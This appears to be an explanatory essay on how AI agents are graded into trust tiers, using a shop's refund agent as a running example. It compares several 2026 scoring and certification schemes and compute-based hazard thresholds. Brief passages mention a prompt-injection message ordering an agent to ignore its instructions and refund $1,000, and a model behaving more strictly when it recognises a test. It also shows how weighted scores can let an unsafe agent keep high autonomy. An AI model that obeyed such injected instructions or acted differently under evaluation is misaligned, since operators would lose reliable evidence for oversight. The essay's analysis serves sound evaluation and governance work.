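# Trust tiers for AI systems: grading by measured traits, and how sorting by proxy fails

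## What a trust tier is and what it claims

A trust tier is one of a few ranked grades that a company, standards body or government can give an AI system. Each grade comes with fixed permissions or restrictions. Tiers matter most for systems that take actions as well as answer questions, because someone has to decide which actions those systems may take on their own.

Suppose a shop uses an AI system to handle refunds, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The system looks up the order, checks the complaint against the shop's refund policy and works out what the shop owes. The shop must decide whether the system may send the money itself or has to wait for an employee to approve the payment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the jobs that suit such systems, because it calls for judgement about exceptions. The guide also lists large refunds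 among the actions that need human oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". A trust tier turns that confidence into a rule about what the system may do without approval.

A model is the trained system as its developer released it. An agent is a model together with the instructions, tools and permissions that let it act. The refund agent's tools are an order search and a payment function. The operator is the party that deploys the agent and sets its permissions, which here is the shop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that the software around a model can include approval checkpoints. The operator therefore chooses whether the refund agent can pay without approval, and two shops could choose differently for otherwise identical agents.

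Before choosing an agent, the operator would like to know its trustworthiness, meaning how reliably it will behave acceptably at this task, including when nobody is watching. This can't be measured directly, because the behavior lies in the future and includes responses to requests that no customer has yet sent. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, gives a more formal reason. If a perfect checker could tell whether any given agent would ever take a forbidden action, one could build an agent that runs an arbitrary program and takes the forbidden action if and only if the program finishes. The checker's verdict would then reveal whether the program finishes, which no general method can determine for every program (the halting problem). The operator therefore has to rely on estimates, though these may still be good for one refund agent, since the proof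 concerns arbitrary agents and all possible inputs.

So the operator measures a proxy, a measurable property that stands in for the one it cares about. It might run the agent on 500 old requests and count how often the agent decides correctly. Some schemes combine several proxies into a trust score, which then determines the tier. *AgentAudit* (2026), for example, takes a weighted sum of ten component scores. In a scheme from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, a human approves the high-risk actions of an agent that scores 41 to 70, while an agent that scores 91 to 100 has full access and is only audited afterwards. Since AWS elsewhere counts financial transactions among the higher-risk operations, the refund agent would need approval to issue a refund at a score of 60, but not at a sustained 97.

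### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

In everyday speech, "trust" means several things that a grading scheme has to keep separate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how people and AI agents hand work to one another, defines trust as the delegator's degree of belief that an agent can carry out a task within its stated limits and in line with the delegator's intent. It later describes trust as a private threshold that the delegator sets and that varies with context. The belief and the threshold are separate quantities, and someone has to compare them to reach a decision. Trust tiers are about that decision. To trust the refund agent is to rely on it to pay without first checking its decision.

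Trustworthiness is a property of the agent and does not change with the operator's opinion. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of the agent's reliability, and Tomašev and colleagues say explicitly that it serves as a proxy. An agent may have paid ten thousand small refunds without a fault and still not meet a shop's standard for a $5,000 refund, because a mistake would cost more and the record contains few similar cases. A new agent may deserve to be relied on but have no reputation. An otherwise reliable agent can also lose reputation undeservedly when it is blamed for faithfully carrying out a malicious instruction from its human user.

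The same paper uses "trust calibration" to mean matching trust to an agent's true capabilities. That definition is a little narrow for a refund agent, which could be able to apply the policy and still pay out whenever a customer pleads hard enough. The shop also needs to account for that weakness when deciding how much to trust the agent.

### From a measurement to a permission

Any scheme that assigns tiers depends on an argument, even if no one writes it down. For the refund agent, the argument might go as follows.

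1. Measurement: on 500 old requests, the agent decided 97 per cent correctly.
2. Trait (a lasting tendency that someone attributes to a system on the strength of measurements): the agent applies refund policy carefully.
3. Expected conduct: it will decide live requests about as well.
4. Tier: it belongs in the top grade.
5. Permission: it may pay refunds without approval.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, find a similar pattern in intelligence testing, where examiners treat a score as a sign of a trait and employers may then use it to select candidates. They borrow an image from the theory of psychological tests, a bridge with several spans, in which one failed span can undermine the conclusion even if the others hold.

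A test result supports a claim about a trait only if the test is fair. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions: the test items must be independent of the model, so that it has not trained on them; they must be a random sample of the relevant cases; and there must be enough of them. With 500 requests, the agent's true rate could be anywhere from about 95 to 98 per cent because of sampling chance alone. The test must also cover the whole trait, not just the part that is easy to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls this requirement content validity.

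Even a fair test's results fit more than one description of what the agent is good at. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) uses Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction to make this point about tests of legal reasoning. In the refund case, "applies the policy carefully" and "recognises the kinds of complaint found in old files" may both fit the agent's results on all 500 requests. But they predict different responses to the first message that orders the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000, an attack that OpenAI uses as an illustration.

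Predicting an agent's conduct from a measured trait is a forecast, and its quality depends on predictive validity, which is how well the measurement predicts later conduct in real use. The live customers, database and payment function must resemble those in the test, and the agent must be the same, since a new model or tool can change how it behaves. Reid and colleagues also separate capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is consistent success over repeated trials. A single pass through the old requests gives little information about whether the agent would decide the same request the same way tomorrow. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may also change how it behaves. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats this as a threat to the validity of evaluations in general. If the refund agent applies the policy more strictly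 whenever a request looks like a test item, the 97 per cent describes only its conduct under test.

A tier can follow from expected conduct only if its cut-offs mark real differences in conduct, which requires more of a score than ranking does. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with new pictures, models did about 11 to 14 per cent worse but kept their order. Such a drop would be acceptable to an operator choosing the best of six agents, but not to one who lets every agent scoring above 91 make payments without approval. Giving a whole agent a single tier also assumes that it behaves equally well at all its tasks. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) instead grades each skill separately, so a sales agent may assess potential customers on its own but never do more than prepare drafts when negotiating contracts.

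What the agent may do in a given tier depends on the cost of a mistake, which no test of the agent can reveal. Suppose that 3 payments in 100 are undeserved and that the shop loses the full amount each time. On $40 refunds the expected loss is $1.20 a payment, probably less than the employee's time would cost; on $2,000 refunds it is $60. The agent and its tier are the same in both cases. Shi and colleagues put the comparison as a ratio:

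safety margin = trust in the agent's current information and plan ÷ risk of the action

Above the upper of two thresholds the action goes ahead, between them a human decides, and below the lower one the system blocks the action. By contrast, *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) computes six levels of authority but leaves whoever deploys the agent to decide what each level permits.

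Good evidence for every step is still not enough, according to Reynolds, because separately supported steps do not automatically join. Two studies must match in the object they examine, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Even when all five match, the join can fail. The argument concerns lawyers who review a system's drafts, but it fits a refund tier in which employees approve each payment. Let B be an agent's test score, D whether it drafts a wrong refund, and Z whether a wrong refund goes out after review. Then

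P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), summed over the possible drafts d.

The formula requires the chance that an error survives review for agents with that particular score, but a study of reviewers may supply only an average over all agents. Suppose two agents handle 1,000 requests each, the low scorer drafts 90 wrong refunds and the high scorer 10, and reviewers catch 90 of the 100. If the shop applies that 90 per cent to both agents, it expects nine wrong payments from the low scorer and one from the high scorer. But reviewers may catch 89 of the low scorer's 90 errors because they are crude, such as a wrong order number, and only one of the high scorer's 10 because they are fluent and plausible. The low scorer then makes one wrong payment and the high scorer nine, the reverse of what the shop expected.

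### Four things that people call trust levels

Writers on AI agents use "trust level" and similar terms for at least four different gradings, and a high grade on one implies little about the others.

Verified identity concerns who an agent is and who is responsible for it. Shi and colleagues observe that security engineers often treated authorisation as a proxy for trust. Once a program had proved its identity and received its rights, they expected it to behave predictably. But an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on the text it takes in, and its credentials are valid in both cases.

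A hazard level grades how much harm a system could do or enable, regardless of its inclination to do it. Governments and developers set these levels for whole models, based on computing power or dangerous capabilities. *KYA* (2026) describes itself as a "trust layer" for agents, but its score rises with factors such as sensitive data and third-party origin, so its scale runs opposite to the AWS one. An agent that scores 97 can have full access under the AWS scheme but needs explicit governance approval under *KYA*.

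Someone chooses how much autonomy to give an agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role, from directing the work throughout to only watching and, in an emergency, switching the agent off. A highly capable agent can be at a low level if it must consult its user before each action, and a weaker one can run alone on simple, well-bounded tasks. High autonomy is therefore poor evidence that the decision to grant it was right.

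The last item is the record of conduct, or what an agent has done in use. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* has agents earn autonomy over time by passing promotion gates from "Intern" to "Principal". It treats identity and behaviour as separate questions, and the refund agent example shows why they need to be separated.

| Grading | Refund agent in its first week | A year later, after the shop raises the payment limit |
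|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | High: valid credentials from a known supplier | High: no change |
| Hazard level | Low: refunds up to $50 | Higher: refunds up to $5,000 |
| Autonomy granted | Low: an employee approves every payment | High: the agent pays alone |
| Record of conduct | None | Long, but almost all of it on small refunds |

The hazard level rises between the two dates because the shop changed a limit, and the long record contains little evidence about the large payments the agent may now make. Some AI safety researchers use "trusted" and "untrusted" in yet another sense, to classify models partly by how capable they are.

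### Wrongly trusted and wrongly distrusted

A grading scheme can wrongly trust an unsafe agent by grading it high, or wrongly distrust a safe agent by grading it low. Whether an agent is safe depends on the task and the permission it is given. A refund agent might be safe to rely on for payments of $20 but not for payments of $2,000, so a single high grade would be correct only for the smaller payments.

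A shop that wrongly trusts its agent pays people it owes nothing. If it wrongly distrusts the agent, it wastes employees' time and keeps customers waiting for their money, and the agent's supplier may lose a sale. This second mistake can also be harder to detect. When an agent works under approval, the shop can at least compare its drafts with employees' decisions. But an agent that fails the entry test is never put to work, so there is no record of its behavior in use that could show the test was wrong.

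Raising the cut-off on a given score means fewer agents are wrongly trusted and more are wrongly distrusted. Both numbers also depend on the base rate, the share of systems in a population that have the property being tested. If nearly all the refund agents on the market are sound, most of those that fail a moderately accurate test will be sound too.

New agents are especially likely to be wrongly distrusted because they have no record. When information about an agent is imperfect, an operator may judge it partly by the average of its group, such as other agents from the same maker. Economists call this statistical discrimination. A belief about the group becomes a stereotype when the operator gives too little weight to evidence about the agent itself. For example, a shop would be stereotyping if it kept requiring approval for the refund agent's payments, despite the agent's long, clean record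 on comparable payments, because a different product from the same maker had once failed.

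## How current schemes score and grade AI agents

Four designs from 2026 start an agent with no record at the bottom or near the middle of a trust scale, then adjust its position according to its conduct. None of them is an adopted standard. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from August, describes an architecture pattern, a template that customers can build from the company's products. The second design is an open specification. Its author, a research fellow of the Cloud Security Alliance, described it on that industry body's blog in February, and his own company offers training and help with adopting it. The other two are Internet-Drafts, working documents in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Each is one person's submission, has no IETF endorsement and expires after six months.

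### A weighted average with a safety floor

Suppose the shop with the refund agent adopts the AWS pattern. The agent starts in the lowest tier, T1, however well it did on the 500 old requests, and at first it can only read and list records. Software then scores it from 0 to 100 on its last 50 actions:

score = 0.25 × accuracy + 0.20 × safety + 0.20 × consistency + 0.20 × compliance + 0.15 × efficiency

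Accuracy measures how well the agent's results match the expected ones. Safety covers whether it keeps to its permitted tools and boundaries, and consistency covers whether its pattern of tool use drifts. Compliance covers whether it reasons before acting and respects its guardrails. Efficiency falls when the agent wastes resources or retries needlessly. The total score determines which of four tiers the agent is in.

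| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0–40 | None | Read and list |
| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Execute and modify, while software flags anomalies for review |
| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

The entry score for promotion to a tier is five points above the bottom of that tier's range. The agent must hold that score across the whole 50-action window, but it loses the tier as soon as its score falls out of the range. The five-point gap stops an agent near a boundary from moving repeatedly between tiers. There is no minimum time, so a busy refund agent could complete its 50 actions in a morning. The actions that lift it out of T1 are all reads and lists, which are weak evidence of how it will handle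 payments. AWS describes no human sign-off for a promotion. The system removes the policy that blocked the higher tier's tools.

A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tier. It checks every call and hides the tools that the tier forbids, so an agent in T1 can't make a payment even if a customer's message prompts it to try. Whenever the shop changes the agent's prompt, configuration or tools, the new version must pass a set of tests that includes planted instructions and requests to leak data, and a single unauthorised tool call blocks the release. Once the agent is live, the system mixes a few invented cases with known answers into its work.

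These controls surround a score that can hide a serious weakness. Let an agent score 60 on safety and 100 on everything else:

0.20 × 60 + 0.80 × 100 = 92

A score of 92 is within the range of the top tier, T4. An agent needs 96 to enter T4, but one already there would keep its place with 92. An agent with perfect scores on everything else needs a safety score of 80 to enter, and that score can then fall to 55 before the agent's average is too low to stay. The same agent with a safety score of zero would still average 80, which is enough to enter T3, the tier that AWS labels "Trusted".

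AWS caps an agent's safety score according to how often operators reject its proposed actions, so a rejection rate of 30 per cent caps the score at 70. By the same arithmetic, an agent with a score of 60 could be one whose operators reject 40 per cent of its proposals, which is an alarming rate.

The separate safety floor is meant for this case. When an agent's safety score drops below the floor, the system immediately demotes it, whatever its total, and reinstalls the last version that passed the release tests. The agent with 60 would be demoted only if the floor were above 60. AWS gives no value, so the shop has to choose one. For a T4 agent with perfect scores on everything else, a floor of 55 or lower would add nothing, because the average would already have removed it from the tier.

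The shop could also combine the five scores differently. A weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A minimum rule takes the lowest score and ignores the others. If an agent scores 100 on everything except safety, the three rules give these totals:

| Safety score | Weighted mean | Weighted geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 96 | 95.6 | 80 |
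| 60 | 92 | 90.3 | 60 |
| 20 | 84 | 72.5 | 20 |
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Under the weighted mean, high scores elsewhere offset a low safety score at a fixed rate, however low it is. The geometric mean penalizes very low scores more, and a single zero makes the total zero. But at a safety score of 60, the two means differ by less than two points, and the agent loses T4 under the geometric mean only because the boundary happens to lie between them. The minimum rule puts that agent in T2, where a human approves its high-risk actions.

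But a minimum over all five scores has the opposite problem. Take an agent that scores 100 on everything except efficiency, where it scores 40 because of frequent retries. The weighted mean gives it 91, but the minimum rule puts it on probation even though it has paid nobody wrongly. The AWS floor is a compromise that applies a minimum to safety alone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar approach to robots and other systems that act physically, holding that a system's level cannot exceed its least adequately supported safety-critical dimension. AWS does use a plain minimum when agents delegate work to one another. The action gets the lowest tier in the chain, so a supervised agent can't use the powers of an autonomous one.

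### Five scores and a human signature

A single total score also hides which weakness an agent has. An agent that finishes its work but is overconfident needs a different response from one that is well calibrated but keeps undoing its own decisions. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) therefore uses five separate scores from 0 to 1, each starting at 0.5. The scores come from a log the agent cannot edit. The software that writes the log also checks each proposed action against the operator's policy, then permits it, denies it or refers it to a person.

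| Score | Weight | What raises it | What lowers it | Half-life without new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 0.30 | The software permits an action in which the agent declared high confidence | The software denies such an action | 60 days |
| Judgement | 0.25 | The agent asks for help, and a person approves, redirects or stops the action | The person approves within 30 seconds, or nobody answers an urgent request | 45 days |
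| Effectiveness | 0.20 | A session reaches its declared goal | A session ends in a policy violation or loss of authority | 30 days |
| Precision | 0.15 | The agent rarely reverses its own actions | It reverses them often | 30 days |
| Adaptability | 0.10 | A revised attempt succeeds after a denial | The agent repeats the denied action unchanged | 45 days |

Precision has a complete formula:

precision = 1 − min(1, r ÷ 0.05)

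Here r is the share of the agent's changes that it later had to undo. One reversal in 100 changes gives a score of 0.8, and five or more give zero. But in Sato's worked example, an agent with one reversal in 47 changes has a precision score of 0.90, while the formula gives 0.57. The example is only illustrative, but an operator who used it to choose a promotion threshold would set the threshold much too high.

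The draft defines the other scores less precisely, so two organizations could follow it and compute different scores from the same log. Effectiveness starts from the fraction of sessions that reached their goal, with extra weight for long sessions, but the draft doesn't give the multiplier. Self-assessment and judgement rest mostly on signals that Sato grades in words, from "strongly negative" to "strongly positive".

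Some of the scores also don't quite measure the traits they are named for. Self-assessment is supposed to show whether an agent knows what it does not know, but it compares the agent's confidence with the software's verdict, not with whether the action was right. If the refund agent confidently pays $40 for a kettle that was never broken, the software permits the payment because it is within the agent's limit, and the score rises. The judgement score can instead be too low, because an agent that rightly makes an urgent request for help gets a strongly negative mark if no employee is available.

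Sato defines a weighted mean of the five scores for people to read, but forbids operators to change an agent's authority automatically on the basis of that mean alone. For an agent to be promoted, every score must reach a threshold set by the operator, no score may be declining, and the last 30 days must contain no strongly negative signal. This is in effect a minimum rule with a separate pass mark for each score. Each score must also be based on at least 20 sessions, but a session may contain little evidence about some traits. In Sato's example, an agent is promoted after 30 sessions with a judgement score of 0.88 that is based on only three requests for help.

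Even then, the software only recommends the promotion. A person has to approve and sign it, and operators cannot switch that requirement off. But operators can write policies that give an agent access to more data once its scores pass thresholds, such as 0.75 for self-assessment and 0.70 for judgement. Access can therefore widen without a new signature, within limits a person has already approved.

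The draft's rules for taking authority away don't quite agree. Its introduction lets operators reduce authority automatically after strongly negative signals, but the detailed rules allow this only for the least urgent reductions and require human approval for more urgent ones. Under those rules, an agent whose session has just ended in a policy violation keeps its authority until someone responds. AWS, by contrast, would demote an agent immediately for a detected injection or a safety score below the minimum.

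Scores also fade when an agent is idle. The distance between a score and the 0.5 baseline must shrink by at least half over each half-life. If it shrinks by exactly half at a steady rate, then

score after t days = 0.5 + (last score − 0.5) × 2^(−t ÷ half-life)

A judgement score of 0.88 falls to 0.69 after 45 idle days. The agent may be no worse, but the evidence about it is older and its tasks may have changed. The same rule gradually raises scores below 0.5, even though another clause of the draft forbids raising any score without new evidence.

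### Identity tiers and a score modelled on credit rating

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) gives each agent a tier for identity and a separate score for conduct. AGTP is a proposed protocol for agents to deal with services and with one another. Identity matters because a record of conduct is of little use if nobody can tell whose it is. Tier 1 is the highest tier, the reverse of the AWS scale.

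An agent reaches Tier 1 when its registrant proves control of an internet domain or when its registration appears in a log that anyone can check. A third route combines proof of a domain with a blockchain signature. Tier 1 agents are eligible for financial transactions and for work across organisations. A Tier 2 agent names an organisation without proving the connection, and it carries a warning. It can only query documents and knowledge bases unless it also holds a cryptographic certificate. Tier 3 is for testing.

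The conduct score runs from 0 to 1, and a new agent should start between 0.40 and 0.60. Hood insists on keeping the score separate from the tier. In Hood's example, a Tier 1 agent with a poor history scores 0.30, while a Tier 2 agent with a good history scores 0.85. The Tier 1 agent would still be eligible for financial transactions, but the service receiving its request would have to decide whether 0.30 was enough.

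The separation is weaker than it looks, because one suggested input to the conduct score is provenance, which includes how the agent proved its identity when it registered. Hood also advises issuers (the organisations that compute and sign the scores) to let a low provenance score dominate the total. Hood advises against a linear average because a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on any other, as in the AWS sum. An issuer that followed this advice would mark down a well-behaved Tier 2 agent because its identity was unproven, and the score of 0.85 in Hood's own example would be hard to reach.

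Issuers decide how to calculate the score, and Hood compares these trust providers to credit bureaus. An agent's permanent identifier serves the same purpose as a person's social security number. A trust provider would gather signed records of what the agent did and reports from those that dealt with it, much as a bureau gathers payment histories and public records. Each then applies its own proprietary formula. A service uses the trust score to decide how much authority to give the agent, as a lender uses a credit score to decide on a loan. Hood expects that different trust providers can score the same agent differently, as credit bureaus can with the same person.

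Hood invites the credit bureaus Experian, Equifax and TransUnion to take on this work, and describes the formula as a provider's intellectual property and "competitive differentiator". The draft recommends but does not require that providers publish their algorithms and weights. It lists the bureaus' dispute and correction procedures as one of their advantages, but specifies none for agents.

The analogy with credit scores is incomplete. Lenders can test a credit score by checking whether borrowers repaid, but Hood does not say what outcome a trust score should predict. Hood defines only three values, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the method for scoring an agent's behavioural history is still on the draft's list of open items.

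The draft is much more exact about how to show that a score is authentic and recent. The issuer signs each score together with the time it was calculated, and a service handling a payment should reject a score more than 30 seconds old. For agents that make payments, issuers should refresh scores at least every five minutes. If an issuer refreshed only that often, each score would be usable for payments for just the first 30 seconds of those five minutes.

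Hood warns issuers against scores that mainly reflect obedience to the issuer's own policies, since such scores measure whether the issuer trusts the agent, not whether the agent behaves well. The warning also applies to Sato's self-assessment score, because its verdicts are based on the operator's own policy.

### Time served and approvals won

The Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework names its grades after job levels. An Intern can only read and report, and stays at that grade for at least two weeks. A Junior proposes actions, and a person approves each one. After four weeks with more than 95 per cent of its proposals accepted, it can become a Senior, which acts within set limits and tells people afterwards. The framework lists refund processing among the uses for this grade. A Senior needs eight weeks without a critical incident and accuracy above 99 per cent to become a Principal,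 which works alone within its domain. The shop's refund agent could therefore issue refunds without approval after six weeks and reach the top grade after fourteen. The published criteria set no minimum number of cases, so an agent can meet the four-week requirement whether it handles 20 refunds in that time or 20,000.

To be promoted, an agent must pass five gates: performance, security checks, a clean incident record, business value and sign-off. Its technical and business owners approve every promotion. The security team must also approve promotions to Senior and above, and a risk committee must approve promotions to Principal. This involves more people in the decision than the AWS pattern does. But the business-value gate mixes trustworthiness with usefulness, so a careful agent could stay at a low grade just because it saved the shop no money.

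The security gate also has a gap, because adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave, becomes compulsory only before promotion to Principal. By then the refund agent would have been issuing refunds on its own for eight weeks. A Senior agent does need a penetration test, which might cover some of the same attacks, but the framework doesn't require that test to include manipulative customer messages, the obvious danger here.

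For a Junior agent, "accuracy" means how often people accept its proposals, which is a reasonable proxy only if those people are checking them. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, argue that almost automatic acceptance may be a sign that supervision has lapsed. In their scheme, a deployment counts as supervised when its log shows reviewers taking time over decisions, editing some proposals and rejecting others. If reviewers approve proposals automatically, the deployment moves to the next autonomy tier, whatever its settings require.

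An approval that takes ten seconds can count in three ways. The Agentic Trust Framework counts it towards the agent's promotion. If the agent had asked for the review, Sato would count the approval slightly against it, for raising a trivial matter. Hsu and colleagues would treat a run of such approvals as a reason to doubt the reviewers. The log doesn't contain enough information to tell which reading is right, because the proposal may have been obviously correct or the employee may not have read it. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally planting an incorrect proposal, which the system intercepts before it takes effect, and counting how many the reviewers catch. A shop that did this would learn how carefully its employees review proposals, which it can't learn from an acceptance rate.

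The framework's supporting case comes from one unnamed healthcare IT team. Its agent spent two weeks as an Intern and then became a Junior, and the team accepted more than 95 per cent of its recommendations without changes. The account includes no incident figures for either grade and no comparison with an agent that skipped the steps. It shows that a team can follow the procedure and that this one was pleased with the result.

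### Certificates and claims about a single deployment

All four designs leave much of the grading to the operator or to an issuer the operator accepts. The main alternatives use outside assessors or narrow what a grade is meant to show.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that a third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, issue autonomy certificates for agents. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument, with evidence, that the agent will not exceed a stated level of autonomy. The certifier runs private tests and, if the results support the argument, issues a certificate for that level. The certificate applies to one set of tools, prompts and models in one environment, and the developer has to renew it when any of these changes. It sets a maximum level of autonomy but does not certify that the agent is safe.

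The paper suggests determining an agent's level by testing it first without help, then with increasing user involvement until it succeeds often enough. An agent that succeeds alone is at Level 5. This test measures how much help an agent needs, but the paper treats autonomy as the developer's choice. A capable refund agent designed to ask before every payment could therefore receive a level at which it was never meant to operate.

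*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* grades the strength of the evidence behind a deployment, from T0, where no claim has support, to T5, where the operator keeps a claim justified as models, tasks and conditions change. Each grade applies to one system doing one task in one setting, so the same robot can hold several grades at once. A robot can also lose a grade when the evidence for it expires, even if nothing has gone wrong. The paper presents the levels as an analytical aid and leaves numerical thresholds to later standards for each field.

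*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes certifying agents before release. Its Trust Certificate gives an agent one of three verdicts (approved, conditional or rejected) after simulated tests derived from a formal description of the rules in its industry. In a pilot with 1,800 test scenarios, this method covered 48.3 per cent of the regulatory requirements, against 33.1 per cent for tests built around invented user types. Its lead over simply prompting a model to write tests was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results concern test coverage and do not show that approved agents cause fewer incidents.

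Tuan and Sanyal also describe an agent on trial at a Vietnamese bank that handled 27 customer checks correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a badly configured rule had stripped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. The fault lay in how the agent was set up for that job, so a supplier certifying the same product after testing it with English names might never have found it.

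In Agent Reliability Profiles, a working draft circulated in September 2026, Hsu and colleagues argue that a vendor's certification is insufficient on its own, because the bank or other institution decides which credentials, tools and limits the agent gets. Each Profile therefore describes one deployment. It records an autonomy tier, the agent's intended setting, the kinds of action it may and may not take, and the controls around it. T0 means the agent cannot act, T4 means it acts without approval at the time, and U means nobody has properly specified its limits.

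A higher tier in this scheme indicates more autonomy and is not a reward for good conduct. The scheme considers the kind of action separately. On that measure alone, an autonomous agent that only reads records carries less risk than one that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with a click. If an agent fails a safety floor, the institution cannot issue the Profile, however good the agent's average performance.

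The evidence for a Profile has three levels. At Level 1, the institution compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent. At Level 2, the institution tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. A new tool, wider credentials or a different model can void the Profile. So if two shops used the refund agent, each would need its own Profile, and raising the payment limit could mean testing again.

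### Evidence that the tiers predict incidents

None of these schemes comes with data comparing incidents between its tiers. A simple count would be hard to interpret because agents in a high tier can do more damage and have fewer people watching them. They might have more incidents even if the grading were sound, or appear to have fewer because nobody noticed them. A better test would give agents with different scores the same task, permissions and supervision, then compare what they did.

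| Scheme | What it measures | What the tier unlocks | Who decides | Evidence that tiers predict incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, graduated autonomy | Five weighted scores over 50 actions, plus a safety floor | Tools, and freedom from prior approval | Software, under rules the operator sets | None given |
| Sato, Progressive Trust | Five scores from logged sessions | A higher ceiling on authority | A person, on the software's recommendation | None; the worked example is illustrative |
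| Hood, AGTP-TRUST | Proof of identity for the tier; conduct for a separate score | Eligibility for payments and outside work | The registering platform sets the tier; the receiving service interprets the score | None; part of the scoring method is unwritten |
| Cloud Security Alliance, Agentic Trust Framework | Time, accuracy, security, business value and incidents | Action without approval, then independence within a domain | Technical and business owners, with others for higher grades | None; one team's acceptance rate |
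| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, certificates | User involvement the agent needs | Operation up to a maximum level of autonomy | A third-party certifier | None; a proposal |
| *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, T0–T5 | Capability, safety, safeguards, evidence and governance | Nothing by itself | Left to standards in each field | None; thresholds not yet set |
| Tuan and Sanyal, Trust Certificate | Behaviour in simulated tests before release | Deployment, sometimes with conditions | A gate based on the test results | None; the pilot measured test coverage |
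| Hsu and colleagues, Agent Reliability Profiles | One deployment's autonomy, setting, actions and controls | Nothing by itself; the tier describes autonomy | The institution, with an independent assessor at Level 3 | None given; a working draft |

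## Levels set by computing power and dangerous capability

Governments and the largest developers also grade whole models by hazard level, usually before anyone has built an agent on them. A new model has no record of conduct, and some harms are too serious to wait for one. For example, a developer needs to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon before anyone tries to use it for that.

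A model's hazard level usually determines how its developer must protect it and who may use its most dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies, describes how reaching a capability threshold leads to tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough for a thief to run a copy) and to limits on access.

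A model can be restricted for its computing power or dangerous capability without having behaved badly. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to approved security partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to R&D World (2026), Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. The same ability made Mythos both hazardous and useful, so Anthropic vetted its users. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar programmes.

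The hazard level of the underlying model is nearly irrelevant to the shop with the refund agent, because a model's ability to break into a power company has little bearing on whether it will refund a customer who falsely claims a kettle is broken.

### Counting training operations

The simplest way to set a hazard level is to count the arithmetic operations that went into training the model. For most language models a rough formula is enough:

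training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or just over 10^25, operations.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes such capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The developer may still sell the model, but must test it, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

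The Act allows the presumption to be corrected in both directions. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In that case it considers other evidence, such as test results, the kinds of input the model handles and its number of business users. The Commission can also change the threshold.

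The case for counting operations is mostly administrative. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that compute is measurable, tied to expensive hardware and known before training starts. A developer can therefore work out its duties in advance, which it couldn't do if they depended on a test of the finished model. But De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". A developer can plan a training run to stop just short of the threshold. Better algorithms get the same capability from fewer operations, and further training that uses little compute can change what a model can do without taking it over the threshold.

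GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, but it probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used in AI, reached that conclusion in September 2025. OpenAI had concentrated on training a smaller model further, rewarding it for solving problems, instead of enlarging the first round of training on text. It treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry, a level it had not given GPT-4.5, although it had revised its grading framework between the two releases.

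Ranking the two models by compute would therefore put them in the wrong order. Both very probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, so the EU presumption would cover both. A higher threshold between them would have caught the older model and missed the more hazardous one. This is strong evidence against using compute to set a series of levels, but much weaker evidence against using a single low threshold to decide which models to examine more closely. Epoch also expected the usual order to return with GPT-6, once OpenAI applied the newer training methods to larger models.

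Epoch had to estimate the figures because OpenAI had not published them. A compute count is hard to dispute only when people can check it against the developer's records.

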